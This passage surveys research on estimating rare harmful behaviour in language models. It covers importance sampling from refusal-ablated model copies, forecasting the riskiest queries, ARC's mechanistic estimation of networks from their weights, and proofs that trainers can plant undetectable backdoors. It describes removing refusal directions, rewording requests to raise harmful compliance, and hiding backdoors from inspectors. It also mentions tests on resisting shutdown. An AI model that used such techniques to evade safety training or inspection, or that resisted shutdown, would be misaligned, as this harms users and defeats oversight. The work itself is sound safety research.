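To estimate $r(x)$ with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample answers from an unsafe copy of the model, made by partly removing the activation direction that triggers refusals, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Extreme weights would make the estimate unstable, so they keep the sampling distribution close to the original model's by blending the two models' next-token probabilities and by switching back to the original model partway through the answer.

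The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts.

The estimates are reliable only if the copy produces, reasonably often, every kind of harmful answer that contributes much to the original model's risk. If it rarely produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, as with "green green green" in the earlier example. Errors by the model that judges whether answers are harmful would also cause errors in the estimate.

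Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Some of the estimated probabilities, including one of 5 in a trillion, are far too small to detect with 10,000 samples, so we can't use this comparison to check them.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much smaller probabilities. They defined more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, whose probabilities they could estimate separately. They used GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion weights. To estimate each probability, they trained a copy of the model to make the event more likely, instead of steering activations, and penalized the copy for moving too far from the original. The training uses a smooth stand-in for the event, so it needs no examples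 of the event itself.

For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even including training. After training, each estimate on GPT-2 used only 128 samples. For the average event in this range, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in a billion from one of 1 in a million. But the stand-in has to guide sampling towards all the important ways the event can happen, and a good stand-in is presumably harder to write for "the agent deletes a database" than for an event with a simple definition.

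### A random walk through answers

Dorman and colleagues estimate how often their small model would write stories that are hard to read, without needing an unsafe copy or access to the weights. They start from one story written by the model, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They then keep or reject the new version in a way that favours stories that are harder to read. They repeat this with ten increasing levels of preference in each direction and correct for the preference when calculating the estimate.

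Starting from one fixed opening about a rhinoceros, the walks reached events orders of magnitude rarer than could be found in 4.2 million ordinary stories, while generating about the same number of tokens. This result depends on the walks having visited all the important kinds of extreme story. Dorman and colleagues checked this by comparing estimates from the full walks with estimates from the first half of each walk. Some tail estimates changed by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues trust only their order of magnitude.

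The method also needs a score that rises gradually as outputs get closer to the event. A readability score does this, but a score for whether an answer reveals a password doesn't, because nearly every answer scores 0. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found no cases of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Following a trend from an unsafe model

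Pernice and Aranguri describe another approach in a 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. (A rollout is one sampled answer.) They take the model Qwen 3 4B and a version with its refusal direction removed, and mix the two models' output scores:

$$\text{mixed scores} = \alpha \cdot \text{original} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{unsafe}$$

They estimate how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at several values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common enough to measure. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises, as long as the rate is below 50%, so they extend the line to $\alpha = 1$, the original model. If the rate is 10% at $\alpha = 0.7$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.8$, the forecast for the original model is 0.01%.

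Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the original model never complied with in 100 tries. They tested how well each method could separate those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 tries from those with none. Their method did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and better than importance sampling. But a method that made every estimate ten times too high would sort the requests equally well, so this result is only weak evidence that the estimated probabilities are accurate.

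The straight line was observed in one pair of models, and the researchers warn that it may not hold elsewhere. If safety training had also created a safeguard that takes effect only close to $\alpha = 1$, the true rate would drop below the line there and the forecast would be too high. A failure unrelated to refusals might not become more common in the unsafe model, in which case there would be no trend to extend.

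### Forecasting the worst of many queries

An estimate for one query is a poor guide to the risk of others, even very similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to break the safety training. For Phi-4, a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated risk of about 1 in a million, but one of its rewordings had a risk of 19%. A developer therefore needs to know how $r(x)$ varies between queries, especially among the riskiest ones.

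Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a small test. Let $r_n$ be the risk that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln(-\ln r_n) \approx c + k \ln n$$

They fit $c$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the line to larger $n$, so $-\ln r_n$ shrinks by the same proportion each time $n$ grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a risk of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a risk of $10^{-5}$, the exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 5. The forecast exponent is then about 4.2 for 10,000 queries, a risk of about 1 in 15,000, and about 3.5 for 100,000 queries, a risk of about 1 in 3,000.

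The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, these maxima follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, which gives the straight line.

They tested the forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models from before safety training. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote up to 100,000 queries. To save computation, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of the probability of any harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

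The tail method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of 10. Fitting a bell curve to all the queries' scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Typical queries are a poor guide to the riskiest ones, and GLD had the same problem with typical activations.

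In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they extended to at most 10,000 queries. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown. For these questions, the researchers randomly varied the system prompt, the developer's instructions that tell the model what role to play.

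The forecasts assume that the ten riskiest test queries already show how the tail behaves. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a trigger that always produces a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing it, and in that case the fitted line would be the same as without the trigger. But a service that received 100,000 queries would encounter the trigger twice on average. The largest forecasts also covered only 1,000 times as many queries as the test, which is short of real deployment scale.

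The forecasts also require the test queries and the later ones to come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues report a similar success with 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which makes this an easy test of whether the forecasts hold for new queries.

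Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Rewording alone can make harmful answers more likely. Angell and colleagues found that, in a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original requests, but to 61% when they used the riskiest rewording of each. A forecast fitted to the original wordings would not have covered an attacker who kept rephrasing.

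## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights without sampling

A forecast fitted to sampled queries cannot account for a trigger that none of them contained, but if a trigger can make a network fail, the cause is in its weights. Mechanistic estimation therefore tries to estimate the network's average behaviour from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a detector outputs 1 when the network fails and 0 otherwise, its average output is the probability of failure, so the same method can estimate that probability.

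In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman and colleagues give an example of what knowledge of a network's structure could save. Suppose a detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and the researchers know from the workings of the network that the three are independent. The probability of a flag is then $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Seeing a flagged output by chance would take around $10^{18}$ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes around 3 million. (That is a bare minimum. With a million runs per condition, there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never occurs and the estimate comes out as 0. Ten million runs each would nearly always avoid this.)

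As with the earlier detector that looks for 20 extremes at once, the estimate depends entirely on independence, which the 3 million runs can't confirm. Neyman and colleagues imagine that knowledge of independence would come from an explanation, perhaps as large as the network and written in a formal language, that an algorithm can use to calculate the estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

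Random sampling is hard to beat because it works equally well for any network. If the output has variance $V$, the average of $1/\varepsilon^2$ sampled outputs estimates the mean output with an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2 V$. Neyman and colleagues conjecture that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation. They call this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

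Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with architecture $M$ and weights $\theta$. Its input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and the task is to estimate the average output over random $x$ for a given $c$. The principle is that every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and every choice of weights has an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a constant times the length of $\theta$, such that $\mathbb{G}(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon)$ meets three conditions for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

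- It takes no longer than a constant times the $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network that sampling would use.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

- It is mechanistic.

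The explanation $\pi$ is advice about one particular network. The context $c$ means that one short explanation has to help with many different questions. Without $c$, the explanation could contain the answer, and the estimator could copy it.

To see why advice might be enough, suppose a circuit takes 100 random bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple calculation that treats its gates as independent predicts 50%. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. The estimator instead has to learn the reason for the difference, which could be of several kinds.

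The circuit might use the same bit in two places. For example, treating the two brackets in $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3)$ as independent gives a probability of 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because $x_2$ appears in both. The explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can then correct its calculation without running the circuit.

Or perhaps only the first 10 of the 100 input bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 patterns they can form, for no deeper reason. Then the explanation only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. An estimator with time for 10,000 runs can check all 1,024 patterns and get the exact average. With time for only 512 runs, it can check 512 different patterns and assume that half of the rest give 1. If the outputs are as irregular as coin flips, its expected squared error is then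 about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give.

This last case also shows why the principle is limited to matching sampling. When the behaviour depends on many unrelated facts and there is time to check only some of them, no explanation can help much. Neyman and colleagues expect much larger gains for trained networks because training gives these networks a lot of structure.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

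ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Neyman and colleagues illustrate the idea with an extreme case. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0 and gives no other information. The estimator runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns

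$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

because it knows the outputs for 100 inputs and has no reason to think that the others are similar. For $n = 20$, the estimate is about 0.0001.

The rule is meant for cases where a network could behave well on the tested inputs because they look like tests. An estimator that follows it does not count this as evidence of good behaviour on other inputs unless there is a reason to expect the same behaviour there. The rule may seem wrong for a network that really does output 1 every time, but ARC argues that there should then be a short explanation of why it does, and an estimator given this explanation can return 1.

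The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview of its agenda extends the rule against generalizing from samples to the network's internal activations. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator is not allowed to treat them as correlated in general on that basis. It can still choose at random which inputs to check, as long as it doesn't generalize from them.

The rule can also improve an estimate. The overview considers estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. A natural starting assumption is that the scores are unrelated and average 0. After checking $m$ numbers, the mechanistic estimate is their total score divided by $2^{30}$, while the sampling estimate is the same total divided by $m$. If the scores behave like coin flips,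 then after a million random checks the sampling estimate has a typical error of about 0.001 and the mechanistic estimate about 0.00003. But if the assumption is wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate.

### Building the explanation during training

The principle implies that a good explanation exists, but not that anyone can find it. A stronger version, which ARC calls "train and explain", also covers finding it. Let $T$ be the training algorithm, which turns a random seed $s$ into weights $\theta$. The seed determines the starting weights and the random choices of training data. The claim is that for every $T$ there is an explaining algorithm $E$ that takes at most a constant times as long as $T$ and turns the same seed into an explanation $\pi$ with which the estimator is as accurate as sampling, on average over seeds and contexts.

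In practice, $E$ would run alongside training and record new structure as each step added it to the weights. If it took exactly as long as training, it would double the cost, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. Watching the process also gives $E$ information that may be very hard to recover from the finished weights. For example, if the training algorithm tried a huge number of candidates and kept a freak one, $E$ would have seen this happen. (ARC also relies on access to training as its reply to deliberately hidden backdoors.)

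The estimator doesn't check the explanation, so the method works only if whoever runs $E$ runs it honestly. The accuracy is an average over random seeds, so a particular training run could still produce a network for which the estimate is badly wrong.

### Passing a distribution through a network

ARC has met the standard for one kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights. An MLP consists only of layers of neurons, without the attention heads of a language model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* covers MLPs with $n$ neurons in each of $L$ hidden layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a matrix of weights $W$ and applies the ReLU function to every result. The weights are drawn at random from a bell curve with variance $2/n$, and the inputs from one with variance 1. The algorithm receives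 the weights of one such network and has to estimate its average output.

Every neuron in such a network is a weak mechanism. Its input is a sum of $n$ small terms, so when $n$ is large, the distribution of that sum over random network inputs is close to a bell curve. The algorithm starts from this bell curve and uses quantities called cumulants to track small departures from it.

The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean. The second-order cumulants are the variances and the covariances between pairs. For three variables with mean 0, the third-order cumulant $\kappa(X, Y, Z)$ is the average of $XYZ$. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent coin flips, worth +1 or −1, and $Z = XY$. Each pair of these variables is independent, so the covariances are 0, but $XYZ$ is always 1, so the third-order cumulant is 1. In general, the cumulant of a group of variables is the part of the average of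 their product that the cumulants of smaller groups don't account for. For a bell curve in any number of dimensions, all cumulants of third or higher order are 0.

The algorithm, cumulant propagation, tracks the cumulants up to some maximum order $K$. With $K = 2$, it works as follows:

1. Start with the distribution of the inputs. All means are 0, all variances are 1, and all covariances are 0.
2. Apply the weight matrix. A vector of means $\mu$ becomes $W\mu$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $W \Sigma W^\top$. Higher-order cumulants follow the same rule, with one more copy of $W$ for each extra variable.
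3. Apply the ReLU function, which requires an approximation.
4. Repeat for each layer and return the estimated means of the output.

The matrix step adds no error of its own. ReLU is harder because its average output depends on the whole distribution of its input, not just the mean. If a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0, its average output is about 0.4 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 0.8 when it is 2.

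The algorithm therefore replaces ReLU with a polynomial chosen to fit it well under the neuron's own estimated bell curve. The polynomial is the beginning of a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under that bell curve. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, it begins

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.399 + 0.5\,z + 0.199\,(z^2 - 1)$$

The number 0.399 is the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, 0.5 is the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \cdot z$, and 0.199 is half the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)(z^2-1)$. For a polynomial, a formula gives the cumulants of the outputs in terms of the cumulants of the inputs. For ReLU, the formula has infinitely many terms, and the algorithm keeps only the largest ones.

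### Why a repeated neuron needs separate treatment

Dropping the smaller terms is safe for two different neurons but not for one neuron taken twice. If the inputs to two neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1, and $r$ is the covariance between them, the covariance between their outputs is

$$0.25\,r + 0.080\,r^2 + 0.007\,r^4 + \dots$$

In a random network, $r$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.06 for 256 neurons. The $r^2$ term is then 2% as large as the $r$ term, and this ratio shrinks as the network gets wider.

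A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so the same formula applies with $r = 1$. The first term gives 0.25, but the true variance is 0.341. Keeping only the first term would underestimate every neuron's variance by 27% at any width, and the algorithm would carry this error into the next layer.

The algorithm fixes this by treating each power of a neuron's output as a separate function. To find the variance, it calculates the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2$ under the bell curve exactly, which takes only a one-dimensional integral, and subtracts the square of the mean. It uses higher powers in the same way to find higher-order cumulants. If $K$ is odd, it also tracks one number that is a total over cumulants of order $K+1$ in which neurons appear in pairs. For $K = 1$, this number is the sum of the variances.

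Removing both corrections stopped the error from shrinking as the networks got wider, and the algorithm did worse than sampling. When there are many weak mechanisms, thousands of tiny cross terms can do less harm than a few terms that don't shrink. Only a careful analysis of the errors showed which terms were which.

### How it compares with sampling

For a network of width $n$, sampling takes time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$ to reach a mean squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$, since it needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each. The researchers proved that a version of their algorithm that stores the cumulants in compressed form reaches the same error in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, which is faster by a factor of $n$.

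In the theorem, the error is an average over random weights, the depth stays fixed while the width grows, and $\varepsilon^2$ must be no larger than about $1/n^2$. The activation function must also be a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, though the researchers believe they could extend the proof.

The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and compared each estimate with an average over 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, for the same number of operations, the compressed algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest order tried, $K = 4$. Results for two other activation functions were similar. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard method that spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

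The main weakness of these algorithms is that their error grows with depth. The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows like $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements roughly agree. If so, doubling the number of layers would multiply the squared error by 8 for $K = 3$, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. The algorithms were also often slower than sampling on hardware, despite using fewer operations, because the code spends most of its time on a few inefficient steps. Better programming could probably fix the slowness, but not the dependence on depth.

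### Rare outputs of random networks

To test the method on rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used 205 random networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, and compared third-order cumulant propagation with averaging over 5,695 random samples, which takes a similar number of operations.

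Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, which are 100 times below the smallest probability the samples could detect. It remained the best method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below that limit. For even smaller probabilities, no method did much better than always estimating 0.

Much of the gain came from the third-order cumulants. Fitting a bell curve to sampled values, much as Gaussian Logit Difference does for language models, gave worse estimates. Also estimating the third-order cumulants from samples helped, but calculating them from the weights helped more.

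The estimates can also be used for training. In one experiment, a small network learned to copy a larger random one through repeated weight adjustments that lowered the estimated error, and neither network was run on any input. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. As with activation extrapolation, the method could improve safety by reducing the probability of a dangerous event that never occurs in the samples.

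### A contest on deeper networks

Since the method breaks down with depth, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on it in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026. Entrants wrote programs that receive the weights of a random MLP and estimate the average activation of each neuron in its last layer. AIcrowd scored each program by its squared error, so lower scores were better. Using fewer operations than allowed could reduce a program's score by up to half. For the final ranking, the organizers planned to run each program again on networks that nobody had seen.

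The shape of the networks changed from round to round. The last column assumes that a run takes one multiplication and one addition per weight.

| Round | Neurons per layer | Hidden layers | Operations allowed per network | Random inputs this would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 34 billion | about 32,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion | about 65,000 |

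Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge could use any method, including sampling, but the organizers said they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026).

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 of the challenge tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, but they still expected depth to be a challenge. Phase 2 closed to submissions on 17 October 2026.

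The Phase 1 outcome is unsurprising given the arithmetic of cumulant propagation. Going from 8 to 32 layers at the same width multiplies the conjectured error by 16 for $K = 2$ and by 64 for $K = 3$. By the researchers' own operation counts, $K = 2$ would use less than 2% of the Phase 1 allowance, but extra computation can't reduce its error below a fixed floor. The published version of $K = 3$ would need nearly twice the Phase 1 allowance and about four times the Phase 2 allowance. Entrants who wanted to use the rest of their allowance had to invent a new method or use sampling.

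Combining the two approaches can reduce error. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), the write-up of one Phase 2 entry, uses an estimate that is 75% covariance propagation and 25% sampling. If the two methods' errors are uncorrelated, these weights are the best choice when sampling has three times the squared error of covariance propagation, and the mixture's squared error is then 25% below that of covariance propagation alone. The entry improved on its baseline by 24.85% on 100 public practice networks, using 9% of the allowance. This was a practice score, not a final ranking.

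Public write-ups may be a poor guide to what the strongest entrants did. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by a participant, cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. According to the survey, prizes for the best score give entrants a reason to keep their methods secret.

The matching sampling principle is about the best possible estimator, and the contest only tested what people could find in a few weeks, so the results don't refute the principle. But random networks are supposed to be the easy case, and even there the advantage over sampling depends on the networks being wide and shallow.

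### From random weights to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step would be updating the estimator after each training step, which the researchers expect to be much harder.

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because higher-order cumulants are usually smaller, but they get larger in the earlier network of 1,000 weak mechanisms, which all push up on the same one input in a million. The third-order cumulant of the sum is about 0.001, the fourth about 0.01 and the sixth about 1. Without the rare input, all three would be practically 0. Correcting the bell curve with only the third-order cumulant would slightly more than double the estimated failure rate of 1 in 8 billion, which would still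 be thousands of times too low.

Training or an adversary can create large high-order cumulants like these, but there are far too many possible ones to track them all. With 256 neurons, there are about 370 billion groups of six. ARC hopes the explanation would identify the few that the estimator should track. One idea is to treat the weights as a typical draw from a more structured random distribution, so that the explanation describes the structure and the estimator treats the rest as noise. ARC's researchers suspect that this doesn't quite work as stated. For example, if a network began by scrambling its weights with a function that is hard to reverse, the structure that mattered might be in the scrambled version.

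Progress on trained networks has been slow. In 2025, Neyman and colleagues had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. They could put the required cumulant information into the explanation but had not found an efficient way to sum it. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) develops estimators for other problems, such as the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, but these problems are also random and involve no training.

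The trained networks that ARC understands are far smaller than language models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights. Hilton (2026) released a collection of trained networks in *AlgZoo*, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights, but failed.

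Real inputs are a further obstacle because they make some sampling unavoidable. Nobody can work out from a network's weights how many people will ask for help with homework, for example. ARC's overview argues that sampling inputs is acceptable because nobody has optimized the world's questions to fool developers, whereas training may have shaped a model to look good to them. ARC therefore plans to learn the distribution of inputs from examples and reason about the model from its weights. If the inputs are known to follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, for instance, the estimator can use sampled inputs to estimate the mean, then calculate the model's average output without running it on them. According to the overview, ARC has spent very little time on how to do this for more realistic inputs.

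It also concedes that ARC has no fully understood, non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice, and calls continued failure to produce one "a huge red flag". The theorem therefore supports a claim about typical random networks but not about any particular trained model, let alone one designed to deceive the estimator.

### A stronger conjecture fails

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the work on the presumption of independence and on random MLPs, returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director. He thinks the first of ARC's two main bets, that everything a network does has an explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, which is the bottom of the range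 that David Matolcsi attributed to his former colleagues. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

ARC had meanwhile been trying to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with something precise. Suppose we add up the squared errors of an estimator that has time for one run of the network, for two runs, for three, and so on. For sampling, the total is proportional to

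$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$$

which grows without limit. An estimator with a finite total must beat sampling, though an improvement of roughly a logarithmic factor is enough. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator with a finite total always exists. If so, researchers might have been able to find mechanistic estimators by searching for a finite total, which is a purely mathematical property that AI systems can work with much more easily than an informal idea.

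Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had found mechanistic estimators with finite cumulative squared error for several problems, including random logical formulas. In December 2026, they reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture that this is always possible is very likely false. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, which the researchers checked in the proof-checking language Lean. Quasi-Monte Carlo often has finite cumulative squared error too, so this property does not show that an estimator is mechanistic.

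The matching sampling principle survives, because it requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues say the result slightly reduced their confidence in the principle and did more to reduce their hope of stating it in simple formal terms. They now consider it a strategic mistake to have spent about a person-year on the project, because they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem for them. They have since put more effort into conceptual work and into infrastructure for using more capable AI systems.

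## Undetectable backdoors as a limit on what inspection can guarantee

Mechanistic estimation looks for the causes of rare failures in a network's weights, but there may be no practical way to find them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide certain backdoors so well that detecting them would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The proof covers every efficient inspection method, including those nobody has invented yet.

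Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on applications the company never saw. But the company could have built in a secret way to get any application approved with a tiny change, such as different last digits in the requested amount, and could sell this service to applicants.

### What "undetectable" means

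Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two procedures. One trains a classifier $\tilde h$, which answers 1 or −1, and also returns a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a very similar input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer, so that $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$,

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

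Here $h$ is a classifier from the honest training algorithm, and $A$ outputs 1 if it flags a backdoor. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a number that sets the level of security, much as key length does. The limit $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. An efficient test that flagged 60% of backdoored classifiers and 50% of honest ones would be a poor detector, but it would still make the backdoor detectable under this definition.

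The definition has two main versions. In the weaker one, the test has query access, so it can run the classifier on any input but can't inspect its internals. In the stronger one, the test has full access to a complete description of the network, including every weight.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, whatever the type of model, so that it is infeasible to detect with query access alone. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. These functions make it possible to create digital signatures that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves differently on inputs that contain a valid signature and exactly as before on all others.

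Finding even one input on which the two versions differ would amount to forging a signature, even for someone who can read the weights, so the searches that importance sampling depends on would find nothing. Someone who had seen many triggered inputs still couldn't make a new one. But the weights contain a signature check, and an inspector who recognized it could reject the model without finding a trigger.

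### Backdoors that reading the weights cannot find

When the inspector has full access to the network, the proofs cover much narrower classes of network. The main class has a single hidden layer, whose neurons apply a cosine to randomly weighted sums of the inputs, and training adjusts only the output layer. Any training method can be used, including one designed to resist attacks. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers.

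The tampered numbers contain a faint pattern. Without the key, distinguishing them from random numbers is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. The proof assumes that at least one of two such problems has no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer.

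A reliable backdoor detector could be used to tell whether a table of numbers was truly random or contained the hidden pattern. Someone could use the table as the network's hidden weights, train the output layer as usual, and run the detector on the finished network. A random table produces a network without a backdoor and a patterned table produces a backdoored one, so the detector's output would show which kind of table was used. The detector could therefore also be used to solve the lattice problems. This argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to interpretability tools, ablation tests and heuristic explanations.

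The result relies on the assumption that certain problems on arbitrary lattices are hard to solve. A fast quantum algorithm for these problems would undermine the proof, but it would not affect the result for query access, which needs only one-way functions. Many practical encryption schemes use lattices with extra structure because they are faster, and an attack that relied on that structure would not affect the proof. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA (finding a faint signal that involves only a few of many variables).

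### What follows for inspection

Honest and backdoored networks of this kind get practically the same results on any efficient test. An efficient inspector that never certifies a backdoored network as free of triggers will therefore almost never certify an honest one either. Likewise, a sound but incomplete verifier would fail to certify nearly every honest network of this kind on regions large enough to include the triggered inputs.

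No efficient procedure given only the finished weights can confirm that every clean model has no hidden triggers. Each clean model might still have a short proof of safety, but nobody could find it efficiently from the weights. Someone who had watched the training might be able to supply it.

The theorems do not show that ordinary training produces such triggers, because in the proofs a person plants them on purpose. They also do not show that inspection fails on typical models. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a trainer who only corrupted the training data would probably leave statistical traces.

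### Deeper networks and language models

The cosine network is also a weak example of a dangerous backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that people without the key can efficiently find even better adversarial examples for it than the key holder can, so the undetectable tampering gives the trainer no power that others lack.

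Bogdanov and colleagues repair this for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

Their backdoor does the opposite of the one in the loan example, letting the key holder change any input a great deal while barely changing the output. In a small demonstration, altering an image of an ankle boot changed the network's output much less than replacing it with a picture of another boot did. The key holder's advantage over everyone else grows roughly like $2^{n/m}$.

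Even a test with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$ in telling these networks from honest ones. For a thousandfold compression, this bound is about 3%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is small but not negligible under the 2022 definition, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can come close to the bound.

Honest networks of this type almost certainly have such pairs of inputs too, so a worst-case guarantee that very different inputs never get nearly the same output would also be false for them. If the lattice assumption holds, nobody can find the exceptions in an honest network, but the dishonest trainer knows where they are in the backdoored one.

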